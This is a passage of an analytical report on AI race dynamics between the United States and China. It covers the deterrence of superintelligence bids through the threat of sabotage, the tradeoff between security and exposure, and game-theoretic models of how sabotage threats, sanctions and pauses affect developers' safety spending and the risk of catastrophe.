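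Agreement between Washington and Beijing might not be enough either. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. IAPS likewise thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China, which can still hope to catch up.

Oscar Delaney of IAPS has put probabilities on the main steps. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. Raising each estimate by 10 percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by 10 points gives 15%.

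Delaney's 25% is the chance that China attacks and the United States then gives way, because his second step requires attacks that cause a real delay. It isn't the chance that a threat alone would work. He notes that an American government that foresaw this outcome might choose not to race, at least not visibly. If deterrence worked in this way, there would be no attack to observe, and outsiders would struggle to tell it from a lack of interest in racing.

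### Security against thieves, exposure to rivals

Security that protects models from criminals can also weaken a rival's threat of sabotage. If a rival detects 80% of bids and its sabotage succeeds 90% of the time, it can stop 72% of bids. Security that cut the success rate to 50% would lower that share to 40%, below the 60% needed in the earlier example.

IAPS's policy advice depends on which outcome the reader prefers. Someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into AI projects and disrupt them with cyberattacks instead of missiles. They should also want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Someone who prefers the race should want hardened sites, computing spread over many locations and a promise of severe retaliation.

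A state might try to protect its models from theft while leaving its buildings visible and open to attack. But rivals could then threaten only physical attacks, which is the unstable arrangement described earlier. Inspections could restore some of the lost visibility, though inspectors might learn how to attack the site or copy its secrets.

Private companies complicate this further, because they make many of the security decisions in the United States. No company would willingly tell its customers that it had left its systems open to Chinese intelligence for the sake of strategic stability. Competition might keep security low anyway, since Hendrycks and Khoja expect thorough protection to take a lot of time and effort that a developer would rather spend on keeping up with rivals. But once a government became convinced that AI was decisive for its security, it would probably pay for that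 protection itself. MAIM's critics can therefore argue that the vulnerability it relies on would shrink when the stakes were highest.

### What each government seems to believe

Deterrence requires both governments to believe that a bid could bring dominance or disaster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that MAIM works only if the main players already believe in it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by a Washington think tank, finds that artificial general intelligence is rising among Beijing's AI priorities. But it isn't the guiding aim of the AI community in China, unlike in Silicon Valley, and it might never be.

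Other accounts agree. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers focus on other kinds of progress because of constraints on the industry and government policy. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, by most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which the spread and use of AI matter as much as having the best model. IAPS adds that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

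If these accounts are right, China currently has little reason to risk war over an American project, and an American threat would be aimed at a bid that China isn't prioritizing. The present calm would then be weak evidence for MAIM. China could also be unprepared if its experts are wrong. However, these accounts are mostly outsiders' readings of a large and secretive government, and CNAS itself describes China's approach as a messy mixture that is still developing.

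The reaction to the CNAS study shows how easily a signal can become distorted before it reaches a rival. The study's executive summary recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might act to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), but it doesn't mention military strikes. It also advises Washington to create diplomatic channels with China on AI and to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, which would reduce the need for sabotage.

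Jacob Stokes, the study's author and a former White House official, went further at an online event the following week. He said the United States should start preparing for scenarios that required extreme measures, including espionage and strikes on Chinese data centres, and that defence and intelligence agencies should work out what evidence would justify such measures. He also warned that bombing would cross a major threshold in US-China relations.

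Some coverage, such as OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the suggestion of strikes to the study itself. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, more accurately credits the idea to the official.

*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), calls the idea reckless in the extreme in its headline. It says that the think tank has turned a technology that doesn't exist yet into a reason to attack Chinese civilian infrastructure, and is pushing competition towards a shooting war. One news article isn't government policy, but it shows that a Chinese audience can see talk of prevention as plain aggression. An official who relied on such reports would think the study went further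 than it did.

The two governments could explain red lines better in direct talks. CNAS reports that their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Each side could at least use such a channel to ask what a think tank's proposal meant.

### Restraint and resilience instead

In February 2026 Mazarr proposed an alternative that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment offers complete dominance. Many of the advantages would also take years to turn into weapons or products. He thinks the greater dangers will be a growing number of separate incidents, such as AI-assisted terrorism, which bombing another country's data centres would do nothing to prevent.

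The United States and China would therefore formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI infrastructure much harder to disrupt. Mazarr wants each side to be sure that it could survive an attack and retaliate, which he regards as the real source of nuclear peace. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War and recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient, partly so that American progress can continue.

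In terms of the earlier conditions, Mazarr would stop trying to make sabotage credible and instead reduce the value of stopping a rival's project, since a state that can keep up and defend itself has less to fear from the rival's success. The promise of restraint would be easy to make and easy to break. Mazarr accepts this, saying that there is too little trust for promises to be enough.

His plan also calls for the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, neither side would get the knowledge meant to reassure it. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily defended race would invite panic.

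Resilience looks better if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, because each side could respond to the other's advances as they came. He concedes that a single decisive threshold would change the situation. Such a threshold would strengthen the motive for sabotage but could also leave too little time to carry it out, so MAIM wouldn't necessarily work even if he is wrong about gradual progress.

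### What would settle the main disagreements

| Condition | Evidence for | Evidence against | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see a dangerous project in time | Large training runs need many thousands of chips, and agencies already spy on AI developers | A building reveals little about the research inside, and progress could be sudden | Tests in which a team tries to judge a friendly laboratory's progress from outside, with the laboratory's records as the answer |
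| Both sides recognise a red line | Vague lines have worked for cyberattacks and airspace | AI advances in small steps, and commercial research takes many of the same ones | Talks in which each side separately classifies the same hypothetical projects, then compares answers |
| Sabotage causes enough delay | Big clusters and chip supplies are vulnerable | Copies, spare sites and knowledge survive, and sabotage only slowed AI in exercises | Drills that measure how long a developer takes to recover after losing a given share of its sites |
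| Restraint is worth more than a failed bid | States could keep ordinary AI services | A ban on advanced AI might cost as much as sabotage would | A definite proposal listing what a state that complies may still build |
| Leaders would accept the risk of war | Players in games sometimes attack, and belligerents hit data centres in 2026 | Both countries have nuclear weapons, and a limited delay may not justify the danger | Exercises with serving officials could help, but only a crisis would give a firm answer |
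| Projects stay exposed to states but not to thieves | Strong protection is slow and expensive | Governments will want more of it as the stakes rise | Separate tests of security against criminals and against state-level attackers, repeated as defences improve |

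## Working out what sabotage threats do to safety spending

The threat of sabotage can make an AI developer more careful or more reckless, depending on what triggers the attack. A developer has a reason to hurry if every month of delay brings a risk of attack, but a reason to do safety work if it risks attack only by skipping that work. A successful attack also changes who is ahead, and so how careful each project can be without losing the race.

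### When every month of delay is a risk

Suppose a leading project could launch now but can wait t months to do more safety work. If it waits, its risk of an accident at launch falls to e^(−kt), where k measures how quickly safety work succeeds. Meanwhile, sabotage arrives at a rate of h per month, and a sabotaged project never launches. The project wins only if it escapes sabotage and then avoids an accident. The chance of this is

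e^(−ht) × (1 − e^(−kt))

The project should wait until the benefit of a little more safety work just equals the added risk of attack. The best delay is

t = ln(1 + k/h)/k

and the accident risk that remains at launch is h/(h + k). The table shows the result when k is 0.2.

| Attack rate (h) | Best delay in months | Accident risk at launch | Sabotaged before launch | Launches and has an accident | Wins |
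|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 12.0 | 9% | 21% | 7% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 8.0 | 20% | 33% | 13% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 33% | 42% | 19% | 38% |

Sabotage prevents some accidents by stopping launches. Even so, raising the attack rate from 0.02 to 0.1 increases the overall chance of an accident from 7% to 19%, because the projects that do launch are much less safe.

In this example, a project that has an accident loses only the prize. If the accident also did the project as much harm as losing the prize, the project would wait 3.5 months longer at any attack rate, and the accident risk at launch would halve. Backups that let a sabotaged project recover half the value of the prize would have the same effect, because the project would risk less by waiting.

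The result also depends on launch making the project safer from attack. If rivals could attack just as easily after launch, and the prize went only to a project that survived for a fixed period, the threat of attack would be no reason to hurry.

A rival might also win while the project waits, and this danger drives the rush to deploy in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The formula adds the rival's finishing rate to h. If that rate is 0.05 and there is no sabotage, the project waits 8.0 months and launches with a 20% accident risk. Adding sabotage at a rate of 0.02 cuts the delay to 6.8 months and raises the risk to 26%.

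But mutual sabotage also slows the rival. Suppose it lowers the rival's rate of finishing from 0.05 to 0.02. The two dangers then add up to 0.04, and the project waits 9.0 months and launches with a 17% risk. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that mutual deterrence slows both sides down instead of speeding them up. In this model, deterrence gives a project more time for safety only if it reduces the danger of losing to a rival by more than it increases the danger of attack.

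### Sanctions on unsafe developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers that slow down careless rivals. In each round, a developer works safely at speed 1 or unsafely at a higher speed, which is 1.5 in one set of results. Safe work costs 1 per round, and two competing developers share a market income of 4 per round in proportion to their speeds. The race takes 100 rounds at the safe speed. The winner gets 10,000, or half in a tie, but an unsafe winner may have a disaster and lose everything.

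The 100 developers race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, rather than calculating an equilibrium. The prize is worth about 100 per round, so the market income hardly matters.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 60%. Two safe developers earn about 50 each per round. Two unsafe ones finish sooner but usually lose everything, so they earn about 30 each. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one earns about 60 and leaves the safe one with almost nothing. Unsafe work therefore spreads, even though all the developers would be better off if they all worked safely.

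| Chance of disaster | Better for the developers as a group | Spreads without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

For an unsafe speed of v, the boundaries are 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), as Han, Pereira and colleagues had already found in *To regulate or not* (2019). They also found that developers who start safely and then copy their rival's last move don't change these boundaries in a short race. If the prize is so distant that market income matters more, safe developers can do well without sanctions.

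The 2020 model adds developers who always work safely but slow a rival down after it plays an unsafe round, which also slows their own work. They might report the rival to the authorities or refuse to collaborate with it. If the sanction stops both projects completely, neither earns anything from the race. But two sanctioners who meet earn 50 each, while two unsafe developers earn 30 each, so sanctioners tend to replace unsafe developers throughout the middle range.

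Weaker sanctions work over part of that range. If a sanction lowers each side's speed by 1, the unsafe developer continues at a speed of 0.5 and the sanctioner stops. Sanctioners then tend to replace unsafe developers when the chance of disaster is above about 60%, compared with 78% for safe developers without sanctions. The improvement may not last, because once the unsafe developers are gone, sanctioners earn no more than safe developers who never punish anyone. If these non-punishers become common, unsafe work can spread again.

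When the chance of disaster is below 33%, sanctions can suppress innovation that would have benefited the developers. At a 10% chance, two unsafe developers earn about 68 each and two safe ones earn 50. If a sanction lowers the unsafe developer's speed by 1 and the sanctioner's by only 0.1, the sanctioner wins at a speed of 0.9 against 0.5. Sanctioning then spreads, and earnings fall to 50. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They find that rewarding safe developers with extra speed doesn't cause it, which makes rewards the better choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is.

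Whether that lost innovation was worth having depends on who suffers in a disaster. In the basic model, only the unsafe developer suffers. The boundaries stay the same if the developers in the race share the loss, but harm to outsiders would move them. With a 20% chance of disaster, safe work becomes better for society once a disaster would do outsiders harm worth more than two thirds of the prize. An AI catastrophe could do far more harm than that, so the model's case for tolerating unsafe work applies mainly to failures that do little harm to outsiders.

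The model also includes only sanctions by safe developers against unsafe ones. Han and colleagues acknowledge that developers might slow each other for selfish reasons, for example through cyberattacks, but leave this out. The omission matters because an effective sanction that does the sanctioner little harm also helps it win, so a developer able to impose one would be tempted to accuse careful rivals of being unsafe too.

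Real decision-makers may not copy successful rivals as the model assumes. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with language models in a race with the same speeds and finds that the language models follow more extreme policies. Players choose only between safe and unsafe work, so the experiment doesn't test sanctions.

### Would a safer project escape attack?

The exposure-time example can include a threat that depends on conduct. Suppose rivals attack at a rate of 0.1 per month unless the project follows a 12-month safety programme that they can observe. A project that ignores the programme does best by launching after 5.5 months and wins 38% of the time. If following the programme lowers the attack rate to 0.02 per month, the project wins 72% of the time. The project has an incentive to follow the programme only if rivals mistakenly attack careful projects at a rate below about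 0.07 per month.

MAIM's threat is different because a bid for dominance triggers it, even if the project making the bid has excellent safety measures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives two possible motives for sabotage: a rival's strategic advantage and its development of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Safety spending addresses only the misalignment motive.

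For example, suppose a rival would lose 100 in an AI disaster and 60 if the leader won safely. If the leader cuts its accident risk from 33% to 9%, the rival's expected loss from a launch falls only from 73 to 64, so the rival has nearly as much reason to attack as before. If the rival would lose only 5 from the leader's safe victory, the same safety work would reduce its expected loss from 37 to 14. A promise to spare safe projects is therefore more believable from a rival that mainly fears accidents.

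An agreement can also use a threat other than sabotage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development but continue safety research, where each can respond to cheating by restarting its own programme. With the payoffs Gan chose, the agreement can last 18.9 months, after which monitoring would cost more than the countries are willing to pay. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research extends this to 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable.

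The threat to restart is not always credible. When Gan instead assumes an 80% chance of catastrophe for a race that begins immediately, the leader would rather let the other country cheat than race too. The leader's threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made racing less dangerous.

### Losing the lead that made caution affordable

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of AI racing, shows why a successful attack on the leader can reduce safety even if nobody expected it. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety and otherwise causes a disaster.

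A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the winner. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to

lead/e

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader is 0.4 ahead of its only rival. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.4, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.4. Letting the leader win also gives the rival 0.4 (80% of 0.5), so it has no reason to cut corners. If the leader were any more careful, the rival would.

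The model doesn't include sabotage, but the formula shows what an attack would do if it changed the teams' capabilities before they chose their safety levels. The attacks in the table are illustrative.

| Attack | Gap after the attack | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Leader loses 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Leader loses 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Leader loses 0.8 | 0.4, with the rival ahead | 0.8 | 20% |
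| Rival loses 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Sabotage is most dangerous here when it leaves the two teams evenly matched. An attack that puts the rival clearly ahead does no lasting harm to safety, and an attack on the rival improves safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both capabilities.

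Later models qualify these results. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the gap. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the outcome depend partly on chance. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead matters a great deal. Revealing capabilities can reduce risk if competitors learn that they are far apart, and increase it if they learn that they are close. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of this research, warns against relying too heavily on any single model, including its own.

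The lead can still affect caution when the winner depends partly on luck. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a project has a safety level of 0.85 if it races and 1 if it pauses. Suppose the prize spread is 0.5, a disaster is worth nothing, only the winner's safety matters, and racing against a paused rival is worth as much as an extra lead of σ. If the laggard races, a leader 2σ ahead expects 0.85 from pausing and 0.80 from racing, so it pauses. If sabotage cuts its lead to σ, it expects 0.71 from pausing and 0.74 from racing, so it races.

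*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds an exception when two states are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly capable. The laggard may then gamble on a risky technology because it can't win any other way. The shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, so sabotaging the leader could make the race safer. If the states are only moderately hostile or the laggard is far behind, it is unlikely to gamble until it catches up, so sabotaging the leader could make the race more dangerous.

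Gan's model measures a lead by how long the leader can pause before its rival catches up. A leader that is six months ahead can pause for about 12 months, because the follower progresses more slowly once it has less to copy. In a simpler version of the model, where the follower's own research moves at a constant speed, an attack that halved the gap in capability would shorten the pause to about eight months. Slowing the follower's own research by 25% lengthens the leader's longest pause from 12.0 to 13.5 months, but the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 29% to 24% only if the leader spends the extra time on safety.

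### Security budgets, damaged research and secrecy

A threatened project may take money from safety research to pay for security. In the exposure-time formula, accident risk at launch depends only on the ratio of k to h, so moving the money reduces that risk only if it lowers the attack rate by a larger percentage than it slows safety work. Suppose the attack rate h is 0.1 and the move lowers the speed of safety work k from 0.2 to 0.15. If the added security halves the attack rate, accident risk at launch falls from 33% to 25%. If it lowers the attack rate by only 10%, the risk rises to 38%.

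Sabotage can also damage safety work, for example by corrupting test results or destroying the tools researchers use to study a model. If an attack halves k from 0.2 to 0.1 while h stays at 0.02, the best delay grows from 12 months to 18, but accident risk at launch rises from 9% to 17%. A longer delay therefore does not prove that a project has become safer.

Fear of spies and saboteurs may lead a project to shut out independent reviewers. This does the most harm if the project is too optimistic about its own work. Suppose the attack rate is 0.1 and the project thinks k is 0.2 when it is really 0.1. It launches after 5.5 months, believing the accident risk is 33% when it is 58%. Reviewers who corrected the mistake would give the project a reason to wait longer.

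If the project already knows its risk, review may improve safety less than expected. Suppose reviewers immediately remove half of the remaining danger. In the exposure-time model, the project then launches 3.5 months earlier with the same accident risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this kind of response risk compensation. Reviewers would make the launch safer only if they could also set a minimum standard for it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that secrecy about progress also makes it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace.

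### Which effect governs a given case

No model published in 2025 or 2026 appears to let rivals choose both how much to sabotage each other and how much to spend on safety. Root's last game of mutual sabotage comes closest, but its players don't choose a level of safety spending. Working out how sabotage threats affect safety spending therefore means combining the calculations above case by case, and the answer depends on the attacker as well as the target.

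The most useful question is whether a safer project with the same capability would be attacked less. If an attacker has left careful projects alone and disrupted careless ones, Han and colleagues' model is a reasonable starting point. If it attacks any project that reaches a certain threshold of size or capability, safety work done after that point adds to the project's exposure, and the formula for the best delay applies. A project could avoid this added exposure by doing more of its safety work before it reaches the threshold.

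As with export controls, an attacker's targets are better evidence of its aims than its public statements are. If a government attacks only its strongest competitor, its rivals have little reason to spend more on safety.

After an attack succeeds, the gap between the projects matters more than the original threat. If the attack turned a comfortable lead into a close race, both projects will probably cut back on safety, unless the laggard was already taking big risks. If it pushed a distant rival further back, the leader can be more careful, though it may keep the extra lead instead.

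The project's behaviour gives further evidence. A project that is hurrying to escape attack will shorten the time between finishing a model and launching it, and may drop tests it used to run. One that expects safety work to protect it will want rivals to see that work, which is a reason to publish test results or admit inspectors. If a project spends more on safety but hides it, fear of sabotage is probably not the reason, because rivals won't hold back from attacking because of precautions they don't know about.

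## Checking the fit: uncertain prizes and shared catastrophe

Most of the calculations so far assume that the prize has a known size, one player wins it, the loser gets nothing, each player decides once, and nobody outside the contest gets hurt. AI rivalry doesn't fit any of these assumptions exactly. Departures from the first four cause limited error, because the formulas often still work with a different value for the prize. Harm to outsiders matters more, because a disaster could also take the prize away from the winner.

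### A prize of uncertain size

Suppose both players think the prize is equally likely to be worth 20 or 180. If they are risk-neutral, they behave as if it were worth 100. In the multiplicative model with a = 0.5 and b = c = θ = 1, each still spends 24 on sabotage. If both learn the prize's true value before they choose, each spends 4 when it is 20 and 44 when it is 180, which also averages 24.

Disagreement about the prize's value has a much larger effect. If one player is sure the prize is worth 180 and the other is sure it is worth 20, the first wins about 96% of the time. It spends only 6.4 on sabotage, compared with 44 against a rival that shared its view, because the other player competes so little. The even odds between otherwise equal players therefore depend on their agreeing about the prize's value, and CNAS's account of Chinese priorities gives reason to doubt that they do.

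### Several winners, or none

A risk-neutral player values a 60% chance of the whole prize the same as a guaranteed 60% share of it. The ratio rule can therefore also describe rivals dividing a market, and the formulas for effort and sabotage still apply. The argument that a loser can't punish the winner no longer holds, because in a divided market the victim of sabotage can retaliate later. IAPS gives a reason to keep assuming a single winner, which is that a small lead could grow quickly once one side automates AI research.

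The contest may also end without a winner. If two players each have a one-third chance of winning and the prize otherwise goes unclaimed, a 1% cut in the rival's output raises the saboteur's chance by 0.11 percentage points, compared with 0.25 when the players are equal and one of them must win. The saboteur gains half of what the victim loses, just as it would with a third competitor.

### A loser who still gains

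In the prisoner's dilemma model that Abraham, Kavner and Moon published at RAND, the first country to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, and the second still gets a positive payoff, B, from adopting what the first has built. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, the expected harm from a riskier AGI.

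Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

For example, suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 30%. A country that accelerates while the other holds back gains 12 before subtracting c. If c is 8, both countries race, even though both would be better off at the baseline pace. If B, the value of second place, were 70, the gain would be only 6, and mutual restraint would be an equilibrium. Mutual racing would be one too, because once one country has accelerated, the other suffers c anyway and does better by accelerating as well.

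Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this kind of situation a trust dilemma and argue that it describes the race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does. In a payoff table in *Against racing to AGI*, a country whose rival shows restraint gets 3 whether or not it races, so its only reason to race would be fear that the rival will.

The earlier results about prize gaps still hold, with V equal to A − B. At a gap of 60, each player spends 14 on sabotage in the multiplicative example. But estimates of the total gains from AI are a poor guide to V, because a country that came second could share in those gains. RAND cites $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. If B were larger than A because copying was cheaper than inventing, neither country would want to come first, and sabotaging the other would be pointless.

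### More than one decision

In the repeated version of the model, the countries choose a pace in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose each holds back as long as the other does, and accelerates permanently if the other ever accelerates. If both paces earn the same income in the meantime, restraint can last when c is larger than 12 times the chance that AGI arrives in the current round. With c at 8, that chance must be below two thirds.

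If accelerating alone also brought in an extra 5 during the round, the limit would fall to 43%. Restraint that works while AGI is distant could therefore collapse as AGI gets close. Repetition made rivalry worse in Root's sabotage games, so a modeller can't assume it will help.

### A disaster that ends everyone's payoff

Suppose two equal players compete for a prize of 100, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Each expects 50% × 80% × 100, or 40, before costs. If neither can change the risk, it has the same effect as cutting the prize to 80. Each player's sabotage spending falls from 24 to 19, and the odds stay even.

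If the disaster also lowers each player's payoff by 200, both expect to lose another 40 whatever they do, so their choices don't change. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the cancellation effect. Tan therefore expects smaller disasters, or "warning shots", to do little to slow a race in which the winner still takes everything.

The harm stops cancelling out once a player can change the risk. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and sabotage raises the saboteur's chance of winning from 50% to 60% and cuts the risk of disaster from 20% to 15%. The saboteur's expected winnings rise from 40 to 51, with 8 of the gain coming from better odds and 3 from greater safety. The victim's expected winnings fall only from 40 to 34. Without any risk of disaster, the same change in odds would have reduced them by 10.

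The next table varies what the attack does to the risk. The players' chances of winning are 60% and 40% after every attack.

| Risk of disaster | Saboteur's payoff | Victim's payoff | Saboteur's payoff if disaster costs 200 | Victim's payoff if disaster costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, no attack | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 51 | 34 | 21 | 4 |
| 20% | 48 | 32 | 8 | −8 |
| 30% | 42 | 28 | −18 | −32 |
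| 40% | 36 | 24 | −44 | −56 |

When a disaster means a loss of 200 and the attack cuts the risk to 15%, even the victim is better off. But a victim that agreed with these figures would already have slowed down on its own. An attack of this kind is more likely when the two sides disagree about the danger, and the victim will probably see it as ordinary sabotage.

In the earlier example with ten players, sabotage disappeared because destroying a rival was worth only 1.1 to the saboteur. A shared catastrophe changes this, because cutting the risk of a 200-point loss by five percentage points is worth 10 to each player, however many there are. Sabotage can therefore persist in a crowded contest, but players can also free-ride on each other's attacks. If an attack cost 12, no player would gain by carrying it out alone, even though it would reduce the ten players' combined expected loss by 100.

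Whether disaster gives rivals a common interest also depends on how bad losing is. In the example without the extra penalty of 200, losing and disaster are both worth zero, so a player values safety only if it might win. A player with a 5% chance of winning would value a five-percentage-point cut in the risk of disaster at 0.25. IAPS suggests that China might see little difference between American dominance and a superintelligence that escaped American control.

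### When sabotage makes disaster more likely

An attack can also raise the risk of disaster, for example by turning a comfortable lead into a close race or by destroying the tools researchers use to test a model. It may still benefit the saboteur. If the saboteur would lose only the prize in a disaster, the attack in the table benefits it as long as the risk stays below 33%, before subtracting what it spends on the attack. At 30%, the saboteur gains 2, the victim loses 12, and people outside the contest face 1.5 times the original risk. If the saboteur would also lose 200 in a disaster, the attack benefits it only while the risk stays below 23%.

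The number of projects left after an attack also affects the risk of catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises that risk. In their model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI is worth less than nothing to them. An attack that broke up a leading laboratory and sent its staff and computing power to several smaller ones could raise the risk in the same way. Forcing out a weak competitor could instead reduce it, provided the competitor's resources didn't move to another racing firm.

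Sabotage could also start a war between the states behind the projects. A model that counts only AI accidents would miss this.

### Deciding when to stop

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why firms with such preferences might keep advancing their technology. Their model has two firms, which can't sabotage each other. Each advances its technology at a fixed speed until it stops for good. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, depends only on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

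In the paper's main example, the firms divide a prize by a contest success function, and each firm's prize also grows with its own technology. A firm level with its rival should continue as long as the rate at which progress raises its future profits exceeds the hazard to them. With the paper's sample values, each unit of progress raises profits at a rate of 0.8, with 0.3 from a larger prize and 0.5 from a larger share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, so it reaches 0.8 when technology is at about 3.5, and the firm should stop there.

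If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium goes beyond 3.5, because a firm at that point knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. No equilibrium ends before 1.9, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced at all. If the firms split the prize equally whatever they did, both limits would be 1.0. Competition for shares therefore leads the firms to push the technology well past 1.0, where it is more dangerous, but no further than 3.5.

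Slow monitoring can remove the limit. In another example, the hazard is 1 per period from the start, high enough that both firms would stop at once if they could see each other. If news of a stop takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news rules this out, although each firm would still rather stop second. With a lower hazard, the news has to arrive sooner. At 0.6 per period, the average delay must be below seven periods to rule out that equilibrium.

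Firms may also fear that a rival will never stop, whatever happens. Suppose news takes two periods to arrive on average and the hazard is again 1. If each firm puts the chance that the other is rational below about 9%, both always race until disaster strikes. Between 9% and 17%, stopping together and never stopping are both equilibria. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4%.

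These trust requirements are low because the assumed danger is extreme. If a period is a year, a hazard of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster within the first year. At a hazard of 0.6, the firms race forever in every equilibrium unless each sees at least a 38% chance that the other is rational.

Faster news can make firms less willing to stop. At a trust level of about 8%, both firms are willing to stop together if news takes longer than 2.3 periods. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile when the delay falls below about 0.6 periods.

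Fudenberg and Koh point out that their results change if existing technology stays dangerous after both firms stop. In that case, stopping avoids only the further increase in danger. Under their revised rule, the first example no longer has an upper limit of 3.5. A higher level of danger can prolong the race, because firms that may soon lose everything have less to protect.

### Slowing down and responding late

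In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, firms can slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a constant speed, and the hazard appears only when the leading AI is ahead of that research. Firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does. Pacing avoids the hazard completely but gives up some growth in profits.

Suppose the hazard is constant and firms discount future profits at 12% a year. A year of racing raises a firm's profits by about 8% and lowers its rival's by about 4%, and safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm. If the hazard is below 2% a year, the firms won't keep pacing. Between 2% and 4%, pacing and constant racing are both equilibria. Above 4%, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain from slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

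The lag before deployment makes pacing more fragile in the middle range, because it hides cheating. Firms hold back because cheating would set off a permanent race. At a hazard of 2.1% a year, pacing survives only if the lag is about six months or less. At 2.5% the limit is 2.8 years, and at 3% it is 6.6 years. At 4% or more, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm would not want to race even if nobody caught it.

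Outside evaluators who reported on unreleased models could shorten the lag. That would help most when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, but that may also be when firms see the least need for evaluators.

### What an option to sabotage would change

In the RAND example with c at 8, suppose countries can sabotage any rival that accelerates, and that this raises a restrained country's chance of coming first from 30% to 40%. The rival's gain from accelerating then falls from 12 to 6, which is less than the expected harm, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. If countries instead sabotage restrained rivals and lower the restrained country's chance to 20%, the gain from accelerating rises to 18. Sabotage can therefore stabilise restraint or undermine it, depending on whether countries target accelerating or restrained rivals.

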